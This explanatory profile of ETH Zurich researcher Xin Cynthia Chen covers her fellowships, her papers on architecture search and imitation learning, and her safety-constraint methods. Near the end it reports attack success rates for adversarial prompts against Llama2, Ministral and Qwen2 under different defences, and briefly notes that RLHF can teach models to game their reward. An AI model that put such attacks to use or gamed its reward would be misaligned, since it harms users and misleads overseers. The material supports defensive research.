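# Xin Cynthia Chen: career, research and public positions on AI safety

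## Who is Xin Cynthia Chen, and how did she come to AI safety research at ETH Zurich?

Xin Cynthia Chen is a machine-learning researcher who began a doctorate at ETH Zurich in 2022 under Andreas Krause. She studies how to keep AI systems within safety limits while they carry out a task. She was one of eight students in the first class of Vitalik Buterin PhD Fellows in AI Existential Safety, a programme run by the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies. In the same year she also won a fellowship from the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Before Zurich, she earned a degree at the University of Hong Kong and interned with a research centre at UC Berkeley.

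She appears under several names, and "Xin Chen" is common enough that the link between them needs evidence. Her Future of Life Institute fellow page, *Xin Cynthia Chen*, uses the full form, names Krause as her advisor and mentions the Open Philanthropy award. Open Philanthropy's list of its 2022 class, *Open Phil AI Fellowship*, has nearly the same biography under "Cynthia Chen". In Zurich she publishes as Xin Chen. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* (Chen, As and Krause, 2025) links that name to the other two, because its acknowledgement credits Xin Chen's funding to both fellowships. Only five people in the 2022 classes held both, and only one of them has the surname Chen.

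Her earlier work links the names Cynthia Chen and Xin Chen in a similar way. The conference's web page for *An Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation* (Chen, Toyer and colleagues, 2021) lists the first author as Cynthia Chen, while the paper's first page names her as Xin Chen of the University of Hong Kong. It is less certain that her Chinese name is written 陈欣, because none of these papers or fellowship pages prints it. Many people share that name, so a match on the characters alone would prove little.

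### The field in brief

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its designers or users intend. It is hard because designers cannot give a system their intention directly and must use a stand-in, such as a score, a set of examples or people's ratings. A system can do well on the stand-in without doing what they intended. Chen's 2022 biography describes a broad interest in aligning systems with human preferences, especially where mistakes have serious consequences and "human signals are sparse", meaning people can give only a little guidance.

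Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards*, set it out in the standard notation. At each step the system, or agent, is in some state *s*, takes an action *a*, and receives a reward *r*(*s*, *a*). Its policy, π, is the rule by which it chooses the action. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return:

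G(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ], summed over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks later rewards. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps from now counts for about 0.35. The sum includes only rewards, so anything the designer forgot to score has no weight. A simulated car rewarded only for speed will tailgate if tailgating is faster. Safe reinforcement learning, the topic FLI gave for Chen's fellowship, adds limits that the policy must respect no matter how much reward it would gain by breaking them.

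AI existential safety, a narrower field than AI safety in general, is research on how AI could cause an existential catastrophe and how to make that very unlikely. The Future of Life Institute's *Technical PhD Fellowships* defines an existential catastrophe as one that permanently and drastically curtails humanity's potential, for instance by causing human extinction. The field covers both analysis of the most probable routes to such a catastrophe and of the research that could reduce the risk, and technical work that could, if it succeeds, help make the risk extremely low. An example of the technical work is finding objectives that give an AI system no incentive to deceive its overseers or amass resources.

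FLI also lists work that does not automatically qualify, such as preventing collisions between self-driving cars. Such work counts only as part of a coherent plan to generalise it and apply it to existential risk. This is relevant to Chen because Lindner and colleagues tested their method partly in a driving simulation. Under FLI's rule, using that simulation neither qualifies nor disqualifies the research, because eligibility depends on how the researcher plans to extend the method.

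### From Hong Kong to Zurich

Chen's first documented contact with the field was an internship in the summer of 2020, while she was an undergraduate in Hong Kong. It was at the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), an AI safety research centre at UC Berkeley, whose members mentored eight interns remotely that year. According to CHAI's *Summer 2020 Interns* (2020), Chen worked with "Sam and Scott" on using tools from causality research to help machine learning, with a focus on imitation learning, in which a system learns from demonstrations instead of a reward. These were very probably Sam Toyer and Scott Emmons, Berkeley researchers who became her co-authors on the 2021 paper. Stephen Casper, then at Harvard, was also one of the eight interns, and joined her in the first Buterin class two years later.

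She graduated from the University of Hong Kong with honours. Her funders' biographies don't give her subject or graduation year, but CHAI still listed her as an undergraduate in September 2020, and by 2022 she was about to start a doctorate.

Krause, who took her on, leads the Learning & Adaptive Systems Group at ETH. He completed his doctorate at Carnegie Mellon in 2008 and was an assistant professor at Caltech, according to the Swiss Data Science Center's page *Andreas Krause*. Chen's first paper with him dates from May 2023, less than a year into her doctorate, and its lead author was David Lindner, also at ETH. The paper was about learning safety limits from examples of safe behaviour, a subject she returned to in her own 2025 paper on language models.

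An aggregator site's profile of her also lists periods at Stanford and Columbia and a second supervisor, Florian Tramèr, who runs a computer security and machine-learning lab at ETH. These details are unconfirmed. The funders' biographies mention none of them, but they were written around the start of her doctorate and could not have included a later visit or co-supervisor. Her only co-authors on the 2025 paper are Yarden As and Krause, both at ETH, which is consistent with Krause being her sole supervisor but does not rule out a second.

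There is almost no record of why she chose this field. The biography on her Future of Life Institute page has one line about motive, a hope of building AI that makes the world better over the long term. Fellowship biographies usually contain lines like this, so it is weak evidence of her reasons.

### The Buterin fellowship

FLI announced the scheme, named after Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, on 21 September 2021. CoinDesk (2021) reported that it had one programme for doctoral students and one for postdoctoral researchers, both for "existential safety research" in AI. Buterin funded the fellowships with part of a large gift of tokens from the developers of shiba inu, another cryptocurrency, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Thanks Shiba Inu Community as Grant Program Begins* (2022).

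The first class became public on 20 July 2022. Jones (2022), in *FLI July 2022 Newsletter*, reports that an outside panel of 25 academics chose eight doctoral students and one postdoctoral fellow from almost 100 applications. Four of the eight students were at UC Berkeley. The others were Casper at MIT, Usman Anwar at Cambridge, Zhijing Jin at the Max Planck Institute in Germany, and Chen. Their topics ranged from interpretability to the use of causality in language processing. Anwar's topic was the closest to Chen's because it included inverse constrained reinforcement learning, which tries to infer from an agent's behaviour which constraints it was following.

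The award funds five years of a doctorate and can be extended. At universities in the United States, Britain and Canada, it covered tuition, fees and a stipend of up to $40,000 a year, plus $10,000 for research costs such as travel and computing. Elsewhere, FLI adjusts the stipend to local conditions, so Chen's stipend in Zurich may not be $40,000. Jones doesn't give the Zurich amount.

Students in any country may apply for the FLI grant, though the amount depends on whether they study in the United States, Britain or Canada. CoinDesk (2022) wrongly described it as a grant for students starting doctorates in those three countries, which would have excluded both Chen and Jin. *Welcome to Apply*, the call for applications for the 2024 round, states that there are no geographic limits on applicants or host universities.

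To keep their funding under the same call, fellows need a place on a doctoral programme and an advisor who confirms support for their work on AI existential safety, with a looser requirement for first-year students. They also submit a progress report of about a page each year, and FLI expects them at its annual workshops. If similar terms applied to the 2022 class, Krause would have had to give FLI that confirmation at some point, but the terms for Chen's year may have been different.

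FLI now requires new fellows to acknowledge its view that leaving for a company racing to build artificial general intelligence, without pushing for strong binding regulation, is a net negative for humanity. Fellows who take such a job within two years of finishing must give half their pay to charity. Jones mentions no such pledge in his account of the 2022 terms, and there is no basis for assuming that it applied to Chen's award. FLI has since paused the programme and is taking no applications in the fall of 2026 while it reconsiders the programme's direction.

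### The Open Philanthropy award

Open Philanthropy's fellowship came first, awarded in April 2022. The organisation recommended about $1.84 million over five years for eleven doctoral researchers in machine learning, which it called an estimate because future tuition and exchange rates were uncertain. It said it selected fellows for academic excellence, technical knowledge, careful reasoning and an interest in making the long-term, large-scale effects of AI a central focus of their research. Fellows had "a broad mandate" to decide which research was most valuable.

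Five of the eleven were also Buterin fellows: Chen, Anwar, Jin, Erik Jenner and Johannes Treutlein. Open Philanthropy and the Buterin fellowship's funder split the cost of these five equally, so Chen held both fellowships but did not necessarily receive two full stipends. Dividing $1.84 million by eleven does not give the value of her award either, because Open Philanthropy paid only half for the shared fellows, and the fellows ranged from students who had not yet started to one already in his fifth year.

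Open Philanthropy marks the shared fellows with an asterisk and describes them as "Vitalik Buterin Postdoctoral Fellows". "Postdoctoral" is almost certainly a mistake, because Open Philanthropy also describes Chen as an incoming PhD student, and Jones lists all five among the doctoral fellows. The only postdoctoral award that year went to Nisan Stiennon, who is not in the Open Philanthropy class.

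Both fellowships were still funding her work three years later, according to the acknowledgement in her 2025 paper. This helps establish her current position, but it isn't evidence of her opinions or that she shares Open Philanthropy's or FLI's views on AI policy.

### The 2022 forum post

A few months after joining the scheme, Chen and Jin wrote a notice for the next round of applicants, *The Vitalik Buterin Fellowship in AI Existential Safety is open for applications!* (2022). It appeared on LessWrong, a forum with a long-standing interest in AI risk, on 13 October 2022. The version on the Effective Altruism Forum, Chen (2022), is dated 14 October. Jin, like Chen, had taken her first degree at the University of Hong Kong, and she had links to both ETH and the Max Planck Institute.

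The post repeats FLI's definition of the field and the funding terms, and gives 15 November as the deadline for doctoral applicants. Shortlisted applicants would get a refund of their application fees for up to five doctoral programmes and an invitation to a session on which research groups are good places to do this kind of work. The session is probably more valuable than the refund to a student outside the few universities where the field is established.

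Chen and Jin then added their own endorsement: "we strongly recommend whoever sees fit to apply!" They had disclosed at the top that they belonged to the fellowship, which was funding them. The endorsement shows that Chen was willing to recruit others to AI existential safety research under her own name, but it is poor evidence of how likely she thinks an AI catastrophe is.

### Her position as of late 2026

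The latest dated first-hand evidence of where Chen works is the May 2025 paper, which lists her in ETH's Department of Computer Science. Chen, As and Krause published it in the proceedings of the 2025 International Conference on Machine Learning in Vancouver. No newer statement about her position from Chen, Krause or ETH has been found, nor has a thesis or a later job.

FLI's website is of limited help. In September 2026, her fellow page still described her as an "incoming PhD student", four years after that had stopped being true. As of August 2026, FLI's list of fellows gave her affiliation as ETH Zurich. That entry has not changed since 2022, and FLI may not have checked it since, although it has updated Jin's entry on the same list to an assistant professorship at the University of Toronto.

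The length of her funding is also weak evidence that she is still at ETH, since five years from 2022 run into 2027 and a student on the normal schedule would still be there now. She is probably still a doctoral student in Krause's group, but the evidence is more than a year old.

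## What did she work on before her doctorate?

Chen's first papers were about automating the design of neural networks, not about AI safety. Between 2020 and 2022 she co-wrote four papers with researchers at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and Sun Yat-sen University, three on automated network design and one on finding objects in laser scans. A fifth paper, with researchers at UC Berkeley, was on learning from demonstrations, which is much closer to her doctoral work. The last network-design paper came out after the Berkeley one, in April 2022, so the two subjects overlapped.

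### Automated network design

In neural architecture search, a program rather than a person chooses a neural network's structure, that is, how many layers it has, how wide they are and which operations connect them. The program proposes a network, trains it, scores it and uses the score to make a better proposal.

Training the candidate networks makes this search slow. In one set of networks that Chen helped to test, training a network to label every pixel of an image took about six hours on average, so 50 candidates would take about 300 hours on one graphics processor. Someone who then needs a network for another task usually starts the search again. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2022) point out in *Arch-Graph* that this discards what the first search revealed about good designs.

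Chen, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *CATCH*, tried to reuse that knowledge. Chen was the first of eight authors and shared lead credit with Yawen Duan, also at the University of Hong Kong. Their method practises on many cheap tasks, such as sorting 16-by-16-pixel images into 10, 20 or 30 classes, before it starts on the task that matters. On each task it goes through the same steps:

1. It trains a few random networks and records their scores.
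2. An encoder turns the networks and scores into ten numbers that summarise the task.
3. A controller, which learns by reinforcement learning, uses those numbers to assemble a batch of candidate networks, one choice at a time.
4. An evaluator predicts how well each candidate would do, and the program trains only the most promising one.
5. The program records the real score, updates all three components and returns to step 2.

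The summary in step 2 comes from scores rather than the images because two tasks can use the same photographs and still need different networks. If the same networks do well on both tasks, the tasks are probably similar.

Chen and colleagues tested CATCH on a public table of 15,625 networks with known results. CATCH could try only about 50 networks per trial, and it found the best one in the table for CIFAR-10, a standard image collection, in 280 of 500 trials. Without the practice phase, it did about as well as older methods, so the gain came from experience on earlier tasks.

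In a second comparison, though, three of the six other methods took less time than CATCH, which needed 22.5 hours to cover three tasks, including 10.5 hours of practice. The most accurate of the six on CIFAR-10 took 10.4 hours and reached 90.45%, against 91.33% for CATCH. The practice is needed only once, so CATCH makes most sense for someone with many tasks.

Research on transfer between tasks also takes a lot of computation, because each new idea needs testing on many networks and several tasks. *TransNAS-Bench-101* (Duan, Chen and colleagues, 2021) provides results for 7,352 networks already trained on seven tasks, so other researchers can look them up. Chen was second of seven authors, again with equal credit to Duan. Of the networks, 4,096 differ in the wiring of a small repeated unit, or cell, and 3,256 in their overall layout. The tasks all use photographs of building interiors and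 range from naming objects to working out how nine shuffled pieces of an image fit together. Training the resulting 51,464 models took 193,760 processor-hours, or about 22 years on a single processor.

A network that did well on one task tended to do well on others, but much less reliably among the best networks. Across the networks with different layouts, the rank correlation between pairs of tasks ranged from 0.43 to 0.82, where 1 means identical rankings. When Duan and colleagues kept only the better half of the networks, some correlations fell below zero.

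They also compared methods of finding a network for a new task. The table gives the average percentile of the networks each method found, so 99 means better than 99% of those available.

| Method | Cell networks | Layout networks |
|---|---|---|
| Copy the best network from another task | 77.17 | 83.59 |
| Random search | 97.91 | 98.18 |
| CATCH | 98.45 | 98.78 |
| Evolutionary search from scratch | 99.06 | 98.74 |
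| Evolutionary search starting from another task's ten best | 99.02 | 99.11 |

Copying did far worse than training 50 random networks and keeping the best. That comparison is a little unfair, because copying uses no training runs on the new task to choose a network. Chen's own method, CATCH, beat random search by only about half a percentile point and lost to a simpler evolutionary method, a much less flattering result than the 2020 paper reported. *Multi-Task Neural Architecture Search Using Architecture Embedding and Transfer Rank* (2025) still used the benchmark to test transfer between tasks.

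Chen had a smaller part in the other two papers. She was fourth of seven authors on *Arch-Graph*, in which Huang and colleagues trained a program to predict which of two networks would do better on a task, rather than each network's score. Limited to 50 trained networks, *Arch-Graph* found designs that ranked on average in the top 0.16% of the layout networks and the top 0.29% of the cell networks.

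She was the fourth of nine authors on *Exploring Geometry-aware Contrast and Clustering Harmonization for Self-supervised 3D Object Detection* (Liang, Jiang and colleagues, 2021). The team pretrained a detector for self-driving cars on unlabelled laser scans. This raised one accuracy score from 49.3 to 52.9 with 5% of the labels, but only from 62.8 to 64.2 with all of them.

It is fairly safe to attribute all of these papers to the same Xin Chen. *TransNAS-Bench-101*, *Arch-Graph* and the Berkeley paper give the same University of Hong Kong email address for her. *CATCH* does not, but its eight authors include all seven from *TransNAS-Bench-101*. The laser-scan paper is very probably hers too, though the evidence is weakest there, since only her university and three regular co-authors (Hang Xu, Xiaodan Liang and Zhenguo Li) link it to her. Its first author was at ETH Zurich, but nothing connects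 that to her own move there.

### Learning from demonstrations

The Berkeley study, published at the NeurIPS conference in 2021, tested whether this general kind of pretraining also helps a system learn by imitation. Chen was the first of twelve authors and shared lead credit with Sam Toyer and Cody Wild of UC Berkeley. The others included Scott Emmons, Stuart Russell, Pieter Abbeel and Rohin Shah, all at Berkeley, and Ping Luo at the University of Hong Kong.

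The study very probably grew out of her 2020 internship at the Center for Human-Compatible AI. The centre's copyright notice appears in the documentation for the study's code, *Empirical Investigation of Representation Learning for Imitation (EIRLI)* (2021). But the centre had described her internship project as applying causality research to imitation learning, and the published study tests no causal method. Either the project changed direction or the study was a successor to it.

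The simplest form of imitation learning, behavioural cloning, treats copying the demonstrator as a prediction problem. Given recorded pairs of an image *x* and the demonstrator's action *a*, training adjusts the policy π to make those actions as probable as possible. It maximises

L(π) = E[ log π(a | x) ], averaged over the recorded pairs.

This can take a lot of demonstrations, because the system needs examples of the full range of situations it might meet, and experts' time is expensive. Representation learning might reduce the number. It trains an encoder, the part of the network that turns an image into a list of numbers (128 of them here), on a side task that needs no expert labels. If the encoder already captures what matters in a scene, the policy should have less to learn from the demonstrations. Chen and colleagues tried five side tasks:

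- recognising two distorted copies of one image as the same (SimCLR);
- matching an image to one from eight steps later (Temporal CPC);
- compressing an image and rebuilding it (a variational autoencoder, or VAE);
- predicting the next image from the current one and the action (dynamics);
- working out which action came between two successive images (inverse dynamics).

The choice of baseline mattered most. Earlier work in reinforcement learning had found that image augmentation alone could match far more elaborate methods. Augmentation means slightly shifting, rotating, blurring or recolouring the training images at random while leaving the correct action unchanged. The study therefore tested plain cloning with and without augmentation.

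The ten tasks came from three simulated suites. Three were control problems from the DeepMind Control Suite, such as making a simulated cheetah run. Four were Procgen video games, with 100 levels for training and another 100 for testing. The last three, from the MAGICAL suite, involved moving to or matching coloured regions. Only the MAGICAL demonstrations came from people. Those for the other seven tasks came from programs trained by reinforcement learning.

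The next table shows five of the tasks. For each task, the last column shows only the best result from the five pretraining methods, chosen after the results were known, which makes pretraining look better than it should.

| Task | Cloning alone | With augmentation | With augmentation and the best pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher (out of 1,000) | 452 | 874 | 907 |
| Cheetah (out of 1,000) | 617 | 690 | 687 |
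| Fruitbot, new levels | 2.2 | 13.7 | 15.6 |
| MatchRegions (out of 1) | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.42 |
| Finger-spin (out of 1,000) | 940 | 730 | 751 |

On average, pretraining beat cloning without augmentation, but it did not consistently beat cloning with augmentation. A poorly chosen side task could also hurt performance, as when pretraining on dynamics scored −3 on new Fruitbot levels.

Augmentation also had problems. In finger-spin, the right action depends on the finger's angle, so rotating the image while keeping the action the same can teach the wrong action. A similar problem may explain the results on MoveToRegion, the only task where all five pretraining methods clearly beat the augmented baseline, scoring 0.81 to 0.83 against 0.74. Cloning without pretraining or augmentation also scored 0.81 there, so pretraining may only have undone harm from the augmentation.

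Chen and colleagues ran each setting at least five times and tested differences at the 5% level, without correcting for the number of tests. The main pretraining experiment has 70 comparisons with the baseline, so luck alone would produce about three or four apparent wins. This is a reason to discount scattered successes, and it makes the overall negative finding more believable.

They also tried training on the side task and the demonstrations at the same time. This helped on most of the control problems but did badly elsewhere. With Temporal CPC, the MatchRegions score fell from 0.43 to 0.01. They noted that if they had used only the control suite, they might have concluded that representation learning usually helps cloning.

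Results with a second imitation algorithm, generative adversarial imitation learning, showed even less sign of a benefit. This algorithm trains a policy against a discriminator, a second network trained to distinguish the policy's behaviour from the demonstrator's. Augmenting the discriminator's images was sometimes essential. In finger-spin, the score was 868 with augmentation and 0 without it.

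Their explanation for the weak results is plausible but untested. In ordinary image classification, a bird and a car look obviously different, but in control, a turn of a few degrees can change the correct action from left to right while barely changing the picture. An encoder that captures the most obvious differences may miss the ones that determine the correct action. In the game CoinRun, the SimCLR encoder responded mostly to the background, not to obstacles or gold.

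The VAE encoder's representations of CoinRun also grouped images by the expert's expected reward rather than by the action it took. The team therefore suggested that representation learning might help more with predicting rewards than with predicting actions. They were cautious because pretraining had not helped the adversarial method, whose discriminator resembles a reward function.

They concluded that representation learning had limited value over well-tuned augmentation, and that its effect depended heavily on the benchmark. The main limit they gave is that they tested only methods that learn a policy, so the result may not carry over to methods that also learn a reward or value function. Another limit that seems at least as important is that in the seven control and game tasks, the encoder trained on the same demonstrations as the policy, so pretraining added no new data. The MAGICAL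 encoders did get 150,000 extra steps of random behaviour, and the gains were still small, but that is very different from pretraining on a huge outside collection of images.

### What later work found

*On Pre-Training for Visuo-Motor Control* (Hansen, Yuan and colleagues, 2022) tested encoders pretrained on large outside collections of photographs and video. On tasks with a simulated robot hand, cloning from scratch succeeded 19% of the time without augmentation and 63% with it. The best pretrained encoder reached 64% when kept fixed and 80.5% when trained further on the task with augmentation. So augmentation was as important as the 2021 study had suggested, but adding pretraining could improve results considerably.

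In more recent results, the effect of pretraining also depends on the conditions. *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports a score of 97.0% on a robot benchmark for a network with a pretrained encoder that kept learning during the task. Its first author is Nanhe Chen, a different researcher. The same network scored 78.1% from a random start and 77.2% with the pretrained encoder fixed. With another type of network, pretraining on labelled photographs lowered the score from 82.1% to 74.5%.

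*Enhancing Visual Domain Robustness in Behaviour Cloning via Saliency-Guided Augmentation* (2026) reports the comparison closest to the 2021 one, with much the same result. Training directly on augmented images did slightly better than adding a representation-learning method. Chen's negative result therefore seems to hold best in the setting she tested, where the encoder learns from little more than the task's own data.

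## How does her doctoral research try to make AI systems safe?

Chen's doctoral work on safety constraints consists of two linked papers. Both present methods for learning the limits on a system's behaviour from examples, because recognising safe behaviour is often easier than writing rules for it. *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* does this for agents such as simulated cars. *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models* applies the idea to chatbots. The language-model paper is her latest known research, and no later paper of hers on reward hacking (scoring well by exploiting flaws in the reward) has turned up.

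### Learning limits from safe behaviour

Lindner and colleagues, with Chen as second of five authors, use a standard model called a constrained Markov decision process. It adds one or more costs, *c*, to the usual states, actions and rewards, and gives each cost a budget, ξ. A policy π is safe if its expected total for every cost *j* stays within budget:

Jⱼ(π) = E[ Σ γᵗ cⱼ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ ξⱼ

These budgets limit averages rather than single events, so a policy in the paper's driving test could collide in up to 5% of time steps and still count as safe, a much weaker standard than the everyday meaning of the word.

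The costs, the budgets and the demonstrators' goals are unknown. The only inputs are recordings of policies that stay within the budgets and a list of measurable features, such as how often the car speeds. Earlier methods required either the demonstrators' rewards or an exact model of how the environment responds to each action.

Lindner and colleagues prove that an alternative, inverse reinforcement learning, can fail. This method works out a reward that would explain the demonstrator's behaviour. Their example has one state and two actions, and each action may be used at most half the time, so the only safe policy is to choose between them at random with equal odds. A reward that explains this behaviour must be the same for both actions, but then always choosing one action earns just as much and breaks the limit on that action.

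Their own method, Convex Constraint Learning for Reinforcement Learning (CoCoRL), relies on a simple fact about averages. They assume that each cost is a weighted sum of the features, so a policy's total cost is φᵀf(π), where f(π) lists its expected feature totals and φ holds the weights. Suppose two policies are safe, and a mixture follows the first with probability λ and the second otherwise. Then

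φᵀf(mixture) = λ φᵀf(π₁) + (1 − λ) φᵀf(π₂) ≤ λξ + (1 − λ)ξ = ξ

So the mixture is safe too. For example, if two behaviours with average features (0.2, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.2) meet every linear limit, so does their midpoint, (0.4, 0.4). Mixing means choosing between whole policies at random, such as turning left on half of all trips and right on the rest, rather than steering halfway between them.

CoCoRL therefore treats every point between the demonstrations as safe. With many demonstrations, these points fill a region with flat sides, called a convex hull. Each side becomes a limit, and an ordinary constrained learning algorithm looks for the policy that earns the most reward for a new task within those limits.

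Points outside the hull are not guaranteed to be safe. In the example, (0.5, 0.5) looks only slightly worse than the midpoint, but the real limit might be x + y ≤ 0.8, which both demonstrations meet and (0.5, 0.5) breaks. Safe demonstrations alone cannot rule this out, so the hull is the largest region that is certain to be safe. CoCoRL would exclude even (0.1, 0.1), because the demonstrations don't show that low numbers are good.

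This caution is a general problem in the field. Kim, Swamy and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations*, report that learned constraints typically forbid everything the expert did not do. They also address this by using demonstrations from varied tasks. Lindner and colleagues prove that with enough varied and near-optimal demonstrations, the hull covers everything needed to earn the highest safe reward. The safety guarantee holds even when the demonstrations are far from optimal, as long as they are all safe. But a single unsafe demonstration could extend the hull past a real limit, and CoCoRL has no way to detect it.

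The guarantee also weakens when the features are estimated from a limited number of recordings. It then holds only with high probability and within a small error, and halving that error takes about four times as many recordings.

### Grid and driving experiments

The team first tested CoCoRL in a 10-by-10 grid with 20 rewarding cells and four constraints on how often the agent could visit ten restricted cells. Over 100 random seeds, CoCoRL consistently found safe policies, and with more demonstrations its reward approached the highest that a safe policy could earn. None of the three versions of inverse reinforcement learning found safe policies, not even the one given the demonstrators' true rewards.

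A simpler baseline kept a perfect copy of every demonstrated policy and picked the best one for the new task. It matched CoCoRL until the environment changed. During training, the agent's moves sometimes deviated at random, and when the test removed this randomness, the copied policies became unsafe. CoCoRL limits how often the agent visits restricted cells, so it could calculate a new policy that stayed within those limits.

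The driving test used a simulated four-way intersection. Apart from the 5% limit on collisions, the car could leave the road in at most 10% of steps, speed in at most 20%, and follow too closely in at most 20%. The demonstrations came from programs, not human drivers. With about 200 demonstrations, CoCoRL found policies that were both safe and high in reward. Policies from inverse reinforcement learning usually avoided crashes but ignored speed limits and following distances when doing so increased reward.

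The limits CoCoRL learned also transferred to new situations. Those learned only from left and right turns worked for driving straight on, and those learned in traffic with cautious drivers worked among aggressive ones. The driving results come from only five random seeds, though. The optimiser also sometimes found no policy inside the safe region, and the program then used a default controller that stops before the intersection, which is safe but gets no reward.

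The transfer to driving straight on also depended on which features the team chose. They inferred the limits from only the four bad events and left out features that recorded which way the car went. If the team had kept those features, "never goes straight" would have been true of every demonstration, and the hull would have ruled out going straight. So CoCoRL learns how much of each bad event is acceptable, but in this test people had already specified which events were bad.

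### From driving to language models

Language models have no short list of bad events to count, so Chen and colleagues look for limits in the model's representations of text, which are again lists of numbers. Their method, the Safety Polytope (SaP), uses several flat boundaries, or facets, to mark out a safe region among these representations. They justify it partly by arguing that reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on a reward learned from people's judgements, can teach the model to game that reward. They cite a 2023 survey of RLHF's weaknesses that Chen helped to write.

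They treat writing as a series of decisions, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next token (a word or part of one). To collect training data, they run text labelled safe or unsafe through the model and save the output of one of its middle layers, which is 4,096 numbers per token in Llama2-7B and Ministral-8B and 1,536 in Qwen2-1.5B.

A single number in such a list often responds to several unrelated ideas. SaP therefore adds a concept encoder, a small network layer that turns the list into 16,384 new features, *f*. Training penalises the encoder for using many features at once, which encourages each feature to respond to a more specific idea.

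Each facet *k* has a list of weights, φₖ, and a threshold, ξₖ. A representation passes if φₖᵀf ≤ ξₖ for every facet, written φᵀf ≤ ξ for short. Training adds a penalty whenever an example is on the wrong side or within a margin κ of the boundary:

- for safe text, max(0, κ + φₖᵀf − ξₖ), added up over all facets;
- for unsafe text, max(0, κ − φₖᵀf + ξₖ), for one assigned facet only.

Each facet is a test, and text counts as unsafe if it fails any one of them. The assignment procedure spreads unsafe examples across different facets so that detecting all the unsafe text doesn't fall to only a few.

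When the model's representation *h* fails a test during writing, SaP looks for the nearest representation that passes, and the model continues from there. SaP measures distance by adding up the sizes of the changes to all the numbers in *h*. For example, leaving the encoder aside, if the limits are x ≤ 1 and x + 2y ≤ 3, the point (0.8, 1.5) meets the first limit but scores 3.8 on the second. Lowering y by 0.4 brings the score down to 3. Lowering only x would take a change of 0.8, because each unit of x counts half as much, so lowering y is the smallest change that works.

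In practice, SaP takes 100 small steps towards an approximate solution. The published settings for Qwen2 weight these steps strongly towards going deeper into the safe region, so the change for that model was probably larger than the minimum.

### Tests against adversarial prompts

Chen and colleagues tested SaP on nine kinds of adversarial prompt, requests designed to get harmful answers out of a model. For each model, they trained SaP on the three most successful kinds from one benchmark, holding back a fifth of those prompts, and then tested it on all nine kinds, six of which were not used in training.

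They repeated each defence over five seeds and compared SaP with six alternatives. Three use prompting or filtering, a fourth uses SaP's facets to refuse rather than steer, and the last two steer with ordinary neural classifiers. The table gives the average percentage of attacks that succeeded across the nine kinds. The averages in the last three rows are calculated from the paper's results for each kind.

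| Defence | Llama2-7B | Ministral-8B | Qwen2-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.92 | 55.77 | 27.57 |
| SaP, steering | 0.26 | 3.25 | 11.81 |
| SaP's facets, refusing | 0.02 | 0.17 | 11.53 |
| Neural classifier, steering | 5.06 | 40.55 | 16.38 |
| Safety reminder in the prompt | 0.70 | 18.59 | 18.76 |

Qwen2's remaining 11.81% success rate comes almost entirely from one kind of prompt, which succeeded every time with or without SaP. The other eight kinds succeeded about 0.8% of the time on average with SaP.

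Refusing stopped slightly more attacks than steering on all three models. The argument for steering is that it does less damage to ordinary answers. Steering barely changed scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Llama2's score went from 45.8% to 45.7%, Ministral's went from 63.4% to 63.3%, and Qwen2's stayed at 52.7%. Refusing cut Ministral's score to 28.5%, not far above guessing, but lowered the other two models' scores by less than two points.

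Under many attacks, SaP made Ministral's answers incoherent. Incoherent answers are unlikely to count as harmful, so they may explain part of the fall from 55.77% to 3.25%. Ministral still wrote coherently in an ordinary conversation test.

### Why a less accurate classifier steered better

The neural classifier was more accurate than SaP at telling safe inputs from unsafe ones on Llama2 (97.28% against 91.24%), Ministral (92.90% against 90.82%) and Qwen2 (87.56% against 83.96%). But it was much worse at steering. A deeper network that nearly matched SaP's accuracy on Llama2, at 91.08%, was no better at steering.

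Chen and colleagues conclude that labelling and steering are different skills, and that steering needs a good geometric model of the representations. This is plausible because a classifier only has to put each example on the correct side of a boundary, while steering also needs a direction that moves the representations to a region where the model still behaves sensibly.

Their results suggest that flat facets are not enough, though. Across seven kinds of prompt, attacks on Ministral succeeded an average of 51.5% of the time when SaP ran without the concept encoder, and 1.7% with it. The same attacks succeeded about 48% of the time with no defence, so the facets alone gave Ministral no protection. The encoder also helped a lot on Llama2, but on Qwen2 SaP worked slightly better without it. SaP's advantage over the neural classifier may therefore come largely from the encoder and how it was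 trained.

### What the facets detected

The team also trained SaP on BeaverTails, a collection of about 330,000 sentences with labels for 14 categories of harm. The training used only whether each example was safe or unsafe, not its category, but some facets still specialised. When the team hid particular words in examples about child abuse, facet 7 responded most to kidnapping, facet 22 to sexual content and facet 26 to bullying. Without the encoder, single facets tended to respond to many categories.

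This could help a developer see why SaP flagged a piece of text, which is harder with an ordinary classifier. But the named facets are selected examples, and many others rarely responded to anything in the training data. Protection against attacks stopped improving at about 20 facets for Llama2 and 30 for the other two models.

### The lost guarantee

SaP uses CoCoRL's flat-sided region but lacks its proof of safety. Calculating an exact hull quickly becomes impossible as the number of features grows, and language models have thousands, so Chen and colleagues fit the facets by gradient descent, which adjusts them gradually. The resulting boundary separates most of the safe examples from most of the unsafe ones. Its accuracy on the three models is 84% to 91%, so some unsafe text clearly falls inside it.

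The analogy also has a gap. CoCoRL's proof is about features averaged over whole runs of behaviour, where a midpoint corresponds to a real mixture of two policies. SaP tests the representation at a single moment, and there is no similar reason for a point midway between two safe representations to be safe. The team relies instead on evidence that language models often encode concepts as straight directions. They say SaP still needs a more rigorous theory, and the existing bounds they cite assume that facets can separate the data perfectly.

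SaP also needs labelled examples of unsafe text, which CoCoRL does not. The labels for the attack tests were crude because they marked every token in an unsafe answer as unsafe, including harmless words at the start. The three models have 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and date from 2023 and 2024, so the results are weak evidence of how SaP would do on the much more capable models of late 2026.

### Are flat facets the best shape?

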